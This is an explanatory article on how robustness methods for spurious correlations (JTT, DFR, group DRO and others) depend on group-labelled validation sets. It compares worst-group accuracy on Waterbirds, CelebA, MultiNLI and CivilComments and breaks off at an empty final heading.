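# Group-labelled validation sets in robustness methods that train without group labels

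## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the role of a validation set

A group-labelled validation set is a set of examples, separate from the training data, each labelled with its subgroup. Researchers use such sets to choose between trained classifiers when they care about accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup as well as overall accuracy. The practice draws attention because of training methods, most of them from 2020 onwards, that aim to protect small subgroups without group labels in the training data. Nearly all of these methods still need a group-labelled validation set, and researchers disagree on how much this weakens the claim to work without group labels.

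### Spurious correlations and groups

These methods exist because classifiers come to rely on spurious correlations in the training data between the class and features that don't define it. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

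In Waterbirds, the background is the spurious attribute, which some papers call the bias attribute. A group consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Its training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two are the minority groups, which are rare because they break the usual link between background and bird. A group label is an annotation that gives an example's group. Papers also use the terms "attribute annotation" and "bias label".

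A classifier that ignored the bird altogether, and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 95%. It would also be wrong on every single member of both minority groups. Average accuracy barely registers such a failure, because it weights each group by its size:

$$\text{Acc}(f)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g(f),\qquad \text{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

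Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_g$ the number in group $g$, and the bracket counts 1 when the classifier $f$ gives the right class and 0 otherwise. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training photographs, so on data with the same make-up a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points. Worst-group accuracy removes the weighting and keeps the lowest of the group accuracies:

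$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\,\text{Acc}_g(f).$$

Some papers report the worst-group error instead, which is one minus this number.

The two measures differ widely in practice. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on Waterbirds with standard settings, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set (weighting the groups as in the training data) and 60.0% on its worst group. The same network made no mistakes on the training photographs in any group, so the gap could not be detected from training accuracy.

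### The four standard datasets

Most of the literature measures progress on Waterbirds and three larger datasets: CelebA (celebrity portraits), MultiNLI (sentence pairs) and CivilComments (comments from online forums). The counts below come from the group-by-group breakdown in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), and the totals are sums over each dataset's groups.

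| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training set | Validation set | Smallest group (training / validation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4,795 | 1,199 | Waterbirds on land (56 / 133) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 19,867 | Blond men (1,387 / 182) |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 82,462 | Entailment with negation (1,521 / 613) |
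| CivilComments, four-group version | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 45,180 | Toxic, no identity mentioned (12,731 / 2,111) |

Waterbirds is the exception in the last column. It has more waterbirds on land in validation than in training because its makers balanced the backgrounds within each class in the validation and test sets. MultiNLI's validation set is large for a related reason. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, so that the rare groups would have enough examples to measure.

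The correlations also differ in kind. In Waterbirds the background nearly determines the label, since 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds. In CelebA 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, against 2.0% of the men. Gender is therefore informative about hair colour, but most women are not blond either, and non-blond women form the largest group. In MultiNLI 76.1% of the training pairs with a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody", "nothing") are contradictions, against 30.0% of those without, but only about 7% of pairs contain one. A classifier that relies on negation therefore gains little average accuracy and still does worse on two small groups, the entailment and neutral pairs that contain a negation word.

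Several versions of CivilComments circulate under the same name. The four-group version combines eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion) into a single yes-or-no attribute. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection for distribution shifts, keeps the identities separate. Each identity has one toxic and one non-toxic group, and the resulting sixteen groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The version in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of twenty algorithms on twelve datasets, has 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003. Worst-group accuracies from different versions are not comparable, so LaBonte and colleagues leave other papers' CivilComments results out of their main comparison.

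### ERM and group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a model to make the average loss on the training data as small as possible, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

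ERM makes no use of group labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses one for every training example. It computes the average loss separately in each group, written $L_g(\theta)$ for group $g$, and minimises the largest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

Reducing the largest group loss limits the expected loss however the group proportions change after deployment. The expected loss is an average of the group losses weighted by those proportions, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss.

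The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. For each example, it raises the weight of that example's group, by more when the loss is high, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups on which the model does badly come to dominate training. Many later papers treat group DRO as an oracle, whose performance methods without group labels on the training data can at best be expected to approach.

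### Hyperparameters, early stopping and model selection

Both formulas leave several hyperparameters to choose before training starts: the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the weight decay or $\ell_2$ penalty (how strongly training discourages large parameters), the batch size, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Early stopping means halting training before the model has fitted the training data completely.

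For worst-group accuracy, these choices can matter as much as the method. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues on CelebA, group DRO with standard settings reached 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM, although it used a group label for every training face. The network had enough capacity to fit every training example, so the loss was close to zero in all groups and minimising the largest group loss had almost no further effect. Raising the $\ell_2$ penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, with a lower learning rate, increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping after a single epoch increased it to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5% and 91.8%, respectively, so selecting among the three models by average accuracy would have picked the one that misclassified more than half of its worst group. Heavier regularisation does not help by itself, since the same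 two changes lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8% and 25.0%, respectively.

Researchers choose hyperparameters and a stopping point by comparing trained models on the validation set, a process called model selection. They use the validation set because training accuracy overstates how well a model performs on new data, and the test set must be kept for the final score. Model selection can involve many candidates. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method and dataset, each run five times. On Waterbirds, the smallest of their four datasets, they trained for 360 epochs and selected the epoch together with the combination, which gives 18,000 possible choices for each method, not counting the repeated runs.

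Which model does best in the comparison depends on the measure. In an invented example, three models have classified 1,000 validation photographs: 700 of landbirds on land, 50 of landbirds on water, 50 of waterbirds on land and 200 of waterbirds on water.

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
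| A | 99% | 74% | 50% | 96% | **94.7%** | 50% |
| B | 96% | 84% | 70% | 94% | 93.7% | 70% |
| C | 91% | 88% | 86% | 90% | 90.4% | **86%** |

Model A has the highest average accuracy, and model C has the highest worst-group accuracy. Compared with A, C gets 25 more photographs right in the two minority groups and 68 fewer in the two large ones, so its average accuracy is 4.3 points lower. A person without group labels could not fill in the four middle columns or the last one. They would have only the average and whatever else they could compute from the class labels.

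### Three levels of access to group labels

Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations. Group labels may be available for both the training and the validation data (which group DRO requires), for the validation data only, or for neither. Yang and colleagues call the last situation the hardest and most realistic.

The disputes concern the middle level. Its best-known method is *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which gives extra weight to the training examples that a first model got wrong. It uses no group labels in training but needs them on the validation set to tune its hyperparameters. A method is label-tuned if its model selection uses group labels, whether or not its training does. Model selection that doesn't use them is group-free.

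Papers tend to describe label-tuned methods by their training alone. In their main results table, Idrissi and colleagues enter "No" under "Groups" for ERM, Just Train Twice and two ways of balancing the classes, but they stress in the accompanying text that "all methods require a validation set with attribute labels". LaBonte and colleagues describe using "no group annotations (other than for model selection)". Even plain ERM can be label-tuned. *WILDS* acknowledges in a footnote that its ERM baselines use group metadata "implicitly (but very mildly)" when the researchers choose a model.

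How much this matters depends partly on how much work the labels take, and the benchmarks are a poor guide to that. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are known because they were chosen when the images were made, and all of MultiNLI can be labelled by searching for four words. With forum comments, someone has to read each one and mark every identity it mentions. The validation set is about an eighth the size of the training set in CelebA, a quarter in Waterbirds and two fifths in MultiNLI. Besides using a labelled validation set to compare finished models, researchers can train on part of it.

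The literature contains four views on using group labels to select a model that was trained without them. Liu and colleagues consider a small labelled validation set acceptable because labelling it costs far less than labelling the training data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) represents the view that any available labelled examples should be used for training, in this case by keeping a network's features fixed and refitting only its final linear classifier on a small set with groups of equal size. A third, stricter view is that a method works without group labels only if it is also tuned without them. This view draws on the finding of Idrissi and colleagues that all seven methods they compared lost worst-group accuracy when models were selected by average accuracy. The fourth view is that something else can replace group labels in model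 selection, either worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found surprisingly effective, or pseudo-groups, which an algorithm infers from the data.

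## The case for a small labelled validation set

Group DRO needs more than 160,000 group labels to train on CelebA. In 2021, Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT) to avoid most of this work by labelling groups only in the validation set. Their results include evidence both for and against limiting group labels in this way.

### How Just Train Twice works

JTT builds on an observation about ordinary training. A network that has trained only briefly, or under strong regularisation, tends to fit the examples that follow the spurious correlation and to misclassify many of the others. Its mistakes on the training set therefore point towards the minority groups, and finding the mistakes takes only class labels. The procedure has five steps:

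1. Train an identification model on the training set with ERM and stop after $T$ epochs.
2. Collect every training example that the identification model misclassifies. These examples form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a final model on the new set with ERM.
5. Repeat with other values of $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the $\ell_2$ penalty, and keep the final model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the labelled validation set.

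Step 4 amounts to minimising a weighted sum of losses:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method uses group labels only at step 5, but the outcome depends heavily on the choice made there. If $T$ is too large, the identification model fits every training example, as the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues did on Waterbirds. The error set is then empty, and the final model is an ordinary ERM model. If $T$ is too small, the network has not learned the task, and its mistakes are less informative about the groups. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range.

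A hyperparameter value that works well on one dataset is no guide to what will work on the next. Liu and colleagues' search selected $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$ for Waterbirds, $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$ for CelebA, and $T=2$ and $\lambda=6$ for both text datasets. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tracked an identification model during training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Early on, it misclassified many of the minority examples, but the fraction it misclassified dropped quickly, and at a different rate on each dataset. Without group labels, a developer can see how large the error set is but not which groups its examples belong to.

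### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues checked which examples JTT upweights by looking up the training data's group labels, which the method itself does not use. Across the datasets, the error set contained between 67.1% (MultiNLI) and 96.9% (CivilComments) of the training examples from the worst group, defined as the group where ERM had the lowest test accuracy. They also computed each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. The worst group's enrichment ranged from 2.2 on MultiNLI to 15.9 on Waterbirds.

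The table gives the breakdown for Waterbirds. The enrichments are published values, and the last two columns are approximate values calculated from them with $\lambda=100$.

| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Photographs in error set | Share of an epoch after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 49 of 56 | 16% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 69 of 184 | 23% |
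| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 136 of 1,057 | 48% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 4 of 3,498 | 13% |

About 260 photographs therefore dominate the training of the final model, and the largest group's share of the training examples falls from 73% to 13%. But more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, a group in which the spurious correlation holds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds and the identification model does badly on the rarer class.

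Removing these examples from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they contribute to the result. Replacing every photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters far more than the particular photographs. Liu and colleagues also tried upweighting the two minority groups directly, using their true labels, and reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. JTT therefore works partly by rebalancing the classes.

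On CivilComments, the error set may do little more than pick out toxic comments. All eight toxic groups have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, whichever identity the comments mention, and all eight non-toxic groups are below 0.1. Toxic comments make up 11.3% of the training set, so an error set containing only toxic comments would give them an enrichment of 8.8. The identification model apparently classified nearly all comments as non-toxic, and the final model then trained on data in which toxic comments weigh six times as much.

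### CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two earlier methods that also train without group labels. One is CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss (the conditional value at risk). If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, no group can have an average loss above this value, whatever the groups are. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) supplied algorithms that make the objective practical on large datasets. CVaR DRO's weakness in the JTT experiments was that the set of high-loss examples kept changing as the model learned. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that set at different points in training, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. JTT had the same problem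 when Liu and colleagues recomputed its error set during the final training. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10.

The other is Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. LfF trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one meant to be free of the bias. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability that it gives to the right class and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$, so the examples that the network already finds easy drive its training. The other network minimises the usual loss with a weight on each example,

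$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased network. The weight approaches 1 when only the biased network struggles. Nam and colleagues presented LfF as free of explicit labels for the spurious attribute. By the account of Liu and colleagues, they did not tune $q$ in their experiments. Liu and colleagues did tune it, on group-labelled validation data, so in their comparison LfF is a label-tuned method.

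### Results with labelled tuning

Every method in the main comparison uses the same labelled validation sets for early stopping and choosing hyperparameters. Each cell lists worst-group test accuracy first, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 75.9% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.2% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
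| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 64.4% / 82.5% | 77.2% / 85.1% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 68.0% / 82.0% | 70.2% / 80.8% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | 57.4% / 92.6% | 60.5% / 92.5% | 58.8% / 92.5% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets among the methods that train without group labels. It beats ERM by 16.2 points on average, and its average accuracy is 4.2 points below the best on each dataset. The headline claim is that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, and the table bears this out. The share is 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, and the mean of the four is 75%. (The abstract that Liu and colleagues gave for their conference talk puts it at 85%, which these numbers do not support.)

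The share of the gap that JTT closes varies a good deal around the mean. It is smallest on MultiNLI, where the error set is also the least enriched. The 95% on CivilComments overstates how well JTT does, because group DRO cannot handle the sixteen overlapping groups of the WILDS version and had to be trained on four coarser ones. Liu and colleagues add that balancing the classes alone does about as well as group DRO on that dataset. For the other three datasets, they took the group DRO results from Sagawa and colleagues rather than retraining the models.

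### The same methods tuned on average accuracy

Liu and colleagues then tested how much these methods depend on the labelled validation set. They retuned CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA, this time for average validation accuracy. They did not retune ERM this way, so the first row of the table gives worst-group accuracies for the closest available substitute, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network with standard settings.

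| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% (standard settings) | 72.6% | 41.1% (standard settings) | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuned this way, JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA, which brings it back to about the level of ordinary training. LfF loses 33.9 and 52.8 points and ends well below that level. Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods "still require validation group annotations" to reach high worst-group accuracy.

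They also report that tuning on average accuracy usually selected a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs of training, which lead a network to fit its whole training set. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that a validation set usually contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, so a model that exploits the correlation scores well on it. A network that is learning to do without the correlation can also get worse on the majority groups for a while, and early stopping may end training during that dip. Selection by average accuracy will tend to favour any setting of a method that produces a model much like an ERM model. In their runs on Waterbirds, the JTT and LfF models with the highest average validation accuracy did no better on the worst group than the ERM model chosen in the same way. They measure such losses with a ratio called the Price of Unawareness.

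On the CelebA figures, nearly all of the gain comes from combining JTT with group-labelled tuning. Labelled tuning raised ERM from about 41% to only 47.2%, and JTT tuned without group labels stayed at 40.6%, but JTT with labelled tuning reached 81.1%. Because the same labels also tuned the ERM baseline, the experiment does not show that JTT's whole advantage comes from the labels. The comparison is rough because the 41% figure for ERM comes from a different set of experiments.

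JTT's apparent gain over ERM also depends on how thoroughly ERM was tuned. For ERM, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty on each image dataset, along with early stopping. For JTT, they combined the same pairs with several values of $\lambda$ and $T$. The values of $T$ for Waterbirds were 40, 50 and 60, which is the range where the method works, so they may have chosen the grid already knowing something about which values would do well. When Idrissi and colleagues later gave every method 50 random combinations and the same labelled validation sets, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds against 85.6% for JTT, and 79.7% on CelebA against 75.6%. With that much tuning, the labels alone produced nearly all of the gain that had seemed to come from JTT in the 2021 results.

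*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reran these methods without group labels, selecting models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where a model does worst, rather than by average accuracy. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on Waterbirds, slightly above ERM's 69.1%, but it was below ERM's on CelebA (48.3% against 57.6%) and CivilComments (51.0% against 63.2%). CVaR DRO did better, with 75.5% on Waterbirds and 60.2% on CelebA, close to what Liu and colleagues had obtained for it with group labels. So the 2021 collapse was partly a result of selecting models by average accuracy, at least for CVaR DRO.

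Gourabathina and colleagues also tested JTT on GRACE, a registry of hospital patients with acute coronary syndrome, in which some age and gender groups are rare. JTT reached 67.2% on the worst group when tuned without group labels and 90.2% when tuned with them. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 93.3% in both cases. Liu and colleagues had expected JTT to do at least as well as ERM given a large enough validation set, because setting $\lambda=1$ turns JTT into ERM. On GRACE, tuning with group labels closed most of the gap between JTT and ERM but did not make JTT better than ERM, although JTT's results varied enough between runs that the remaining 3 points may be noise.

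Recent papers are more open about using validation group labels than earlier ones were. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026) classes JTT as "validation-group-supervised", separate from unsupervised methods such as ERM. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT twice for CelebA, at 81.1% among methods with group labels in validation and at 40.6% among methods with none. Both figures match those reported by Liu and colleagues in 2021. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects each method's checkpoint by highest worst-group accuracy and acknowledges that all the methods therefore rely on group information.

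### What the labels cost

JTT needs group labels for validation, so the case for it depends on how few it needs. Liu and colleagues point out that the default validation sets are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets. Group DRO needs labels for both training and tuning, so JTT requires only 11% as many labels as group DRO on CelebA, 14% on CivilComments, 20% on Waterbirds and 29% on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues also found that JTT kept its accuracy with a tenth of the default validation set, or 119 photographs on Waterbirds. A method that trains on its labelled examples can need even fewer. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60.

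Anyone who wants to measure a model's worst-group accuracy needs group labels on some test data, so they must already have the skill and instructions needed to label a validation set. The validation set also does not have to grow with the training set. A company that collects ten times as many comments next year can keep tuning with the ones it has already labelled, as long as the new comments are not very different from the old ones.

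The size of a benchmark's validation set can understate how much labelling would be needed in practice. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds contains 133 waterbirds on land, but it would contain about 14 if they were as rare as in the training set. Finding 133 by labelling photographs at random would take about 11,400 labels, more than twice the size of the training set. The amount of labelling therefore depends on how rare the smallest group is, as well as on how many labelled examples the tuning needs.

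Liu and colleagues concede that labelling even a small validation set requires the practitioner "to be aware of any spurious correlations and define groups accordingly", which they expect to be difficult in real applications. A year earlier, Nam and colleagues had given a similar reason for avoiding such labels altogether, since the people who assign them need to understand the bias clearly. The relevant groups can also change. Gourabathina and colleagues point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination and earlier infections kept changing which groups of patients mattered clinically. A hospital that labelled its validation set in the first months could have tuned JTT carefully for those groups and had no measure of its performance on groups that appeared later.

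## The case for training on the labels one has

JTT uses group labels only to compare finished models. On CelebA, the group labels of 19,867 faces therefore affect the final network only through the choice of a few hyperparameters and a stopping point. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson objected to this practice in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They pointed out that nearly every method for dealing with spurious correlations tunes on group-labelled data, and argued that anyone who has such data should use it "to find a better model instead of just tuning the hyper-parameters".

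Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, ask how low the worst-group loss can go if a method makes full use of a fixed number of group-labelled examples. Their question implies that methods should be compared by the worst-group accuracy they get from the same number of labels. JTT needs the same annotation work as a method that trains on the validation set, so avoiding group labels in training is no advantage in itself.

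### Deep feature reweighting

The best-known method of this kind, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from a finding about what ERM networks learn. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds and found that its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary photographs and 93.7% on copies with a plain grey background. For a network trained without any minority examples, the figure rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as it had. Their mistakes came from how much weight they gave the background relative to the bird.

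Much of this weighing happens in the last layer, which multiplies each feature that the network has computed by a weight and adds up the results. DFR replaces only this layer:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with ERM, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Run the labelled validation examples through the network and record their features $\phi(x)$.
3. Split the validation set in half. In one half, keep every example of the smallest group and a random selection of equal size from each other group.
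4. Fit a new linear classifier to this balanced subset at each of seven penalty strengths, and choose the strength with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half.
5. Draw ten balanced subsets from the full validation set, fit a classifier to each with the chosen penalty, and average their weights.

With two classes coded as $y=\pm1$, each fit to a balanced subset $B$ solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

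The penalty $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many of them to exactly zero. DFR needs it because the image network has 2,048 features, while a balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has only 532 photographs (133 from each group). Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

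Averaging fits from several balanced subsets compensates for the examples that balancing discards. On CelebA, a balanced subset holds 728 faces. A single fit reached about 85% accuracy on the worst group, and the average of three reached 88.6%. Ten subsets can contain at most 28% of the labelled faces (5,642), so DFR's final fit leaves most of CelebA's labels unused, though nearly all of these belong to the larger groups.

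Group labels are also more useful for refitting the last layer when the network has not already trained on the labelled examples. Kirichenko and colleagues tried refitting on balanced subsets of the training set, which has more than seven times as many blond men as the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they refitted on the validation set. They attribute the gap to the network computing different features for minority examples it has trained on than for unseen examples in the same group. When they kept the minority group out of the first stage and used it only for refitting, accuracy rose to 89.0%.

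DFR also depends less on tuning than JTT does. Across eight settings of the first stage on Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, and DFR raised all eight to between 88.0% and 93.1%. It does need good features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose training set is too small to learn such features from scratch, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

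### Spreading the labels to the training set

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the validation labels to infer groups for the training set. Since the class labels are known, only the spurious attribute is missing. SSA trains a separate network to predict it, then runs group DRO on the resulting pseudo-groups. It reuses the labelled examples to tune hyperparameters.

The attribute predictor learns from part of the labelled set and part of the unlabelled training set. On unlabelled examples, it treats its own confident guesses as correct. If $\hat p(a\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives to attribute value $a$, and $\hat a$ is the most probable value, the loss on an unlabelled example is

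$$\ell_{\text{unlabelled}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat p(\hat a\mid x)\ge\tau_{(y,\hat a)}\right]\cdot\bigl(-\log \hat p(\hat a\mid x)\bigr).$$

The predictor labels only training examples it has not trained on, so SSA has to repeat the procedure with different splits to cover the whole training set.

The threshold $\tau$ differs between pseudo-groups because a predictor becomes confident about common groups first. With a single threshold, its predictions for those groups would dominate its training. Nam and colleagues show the effect on CelebA with 5% of the validation labels. A single threshold admitted 45,897 non-blond women and 712 blond men. Separate thresholds, set so that each group contributes about equally, admitted 501 and 716, and raised the predictor's accuracy on blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

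### Retraining on a separate split

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, developed last-layer retraining at the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues. Their method, CROIS, also starts with an ERM network, using the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy. It then refits the last layer with group DRO on half of the labelled validation set and uses the other half to select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy.

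CROIS can use every example in the first half, because group DRO adjusts the weights of the groups and does not need groups of equal size. It never fits the model to the second half, so the worst-group accuracy measured there applies to the model that CROIS returns, though it is slightly optimistic because it was used for selection. DFR's final fit uses both halves of the validation set, including every example of the smallest group, so checking its worst-group accuracy requires more labelled data.

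Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem with reusing training examples. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 69.2% when they refitted the last layer on data the network had already seen, and 90.6% when they held back 30% of the training set for refitting. The refitting algorithm also mattered, especially for text. In a comparison using shared features on MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0% and fitting to a balanced subset reached 64.0%. DFR's 74.7% on the same dataset suggests that its penalty and averaging make up much of this difference.

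### Results with the same labels

The first four methods in the table have group labels only for the standard validation set. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Use of the validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (WILDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Model selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer, choosing its penalty | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
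| SSA | Training an attribute predictor, model selection | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| CROIS | Half for fitting the last layer, half for model selection | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | Model selection (training labels as well) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

All three methods that train on the validation labels beat JTT on every dataset, and all come within about 3 points of group DRO, which also uses a group label for every training example. The gain over JTT is 7 to 9 points on CelebA and 2 to 5 on MultiNLI. On CivilComments it is at most one point, which is within the variation between runs for some of the methods. Average accuracy is also higher than JTT's for all three on CelebA and MultiNLI, within 1.2 points of it on Waterbirds, and 0.5 to 3.9 points lower on CivilComments. (Nguyen and colleagues print 88.1% for JTT on CelebA, apparently a misprint for the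 81.1% in the original paper.)

The Waterbirds result is less straightforward because, as Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues point out in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), the validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. A method that trains on the validation set therefore gets many more minority photographs than JTT does, as well as their labels. Extra minority photographs cannot explain the gain on CelebA, whose validation set has far fewer blond men than its training set.

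Even when Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM thoroughly with the same labels, it still scored about 7 points below DFR on Waterbirds and 9 points below on CelebA. These results come from different researchers' experiments, but the comparison supports the claim that using labels only for selection leaves some of their value unused.

Jain and colleagues also found a way to exploit the labels without fitting a model to the validation examples. Their method, D3M, estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct class on each validation example. The average of these effects over validation group $g$ is $\tau_i(g)$ for training example $i$. With $L_g$ as the model's loss on that group, the example's score is

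$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{L_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{L_g}}.$$

Groups with a high loss get more weight. D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, it reached 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 88.4% for DFR and 81.6% for JTT. It also beat DFR on MultiNLI, with 76.0% against 74.7%, but DFR did better on Waterbirds, with 89.0% against 87.2%. Computing the scores takes a lot of compute, because Jain and colleagues averaged them over 100 trials and trained a model in each. Their Waterbirds result for JTT, 63.6%, is also 23 points below the one originally reported, so the size of JTT's disadvantage depends heavily on who runs it.

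### Training sets with some group labels

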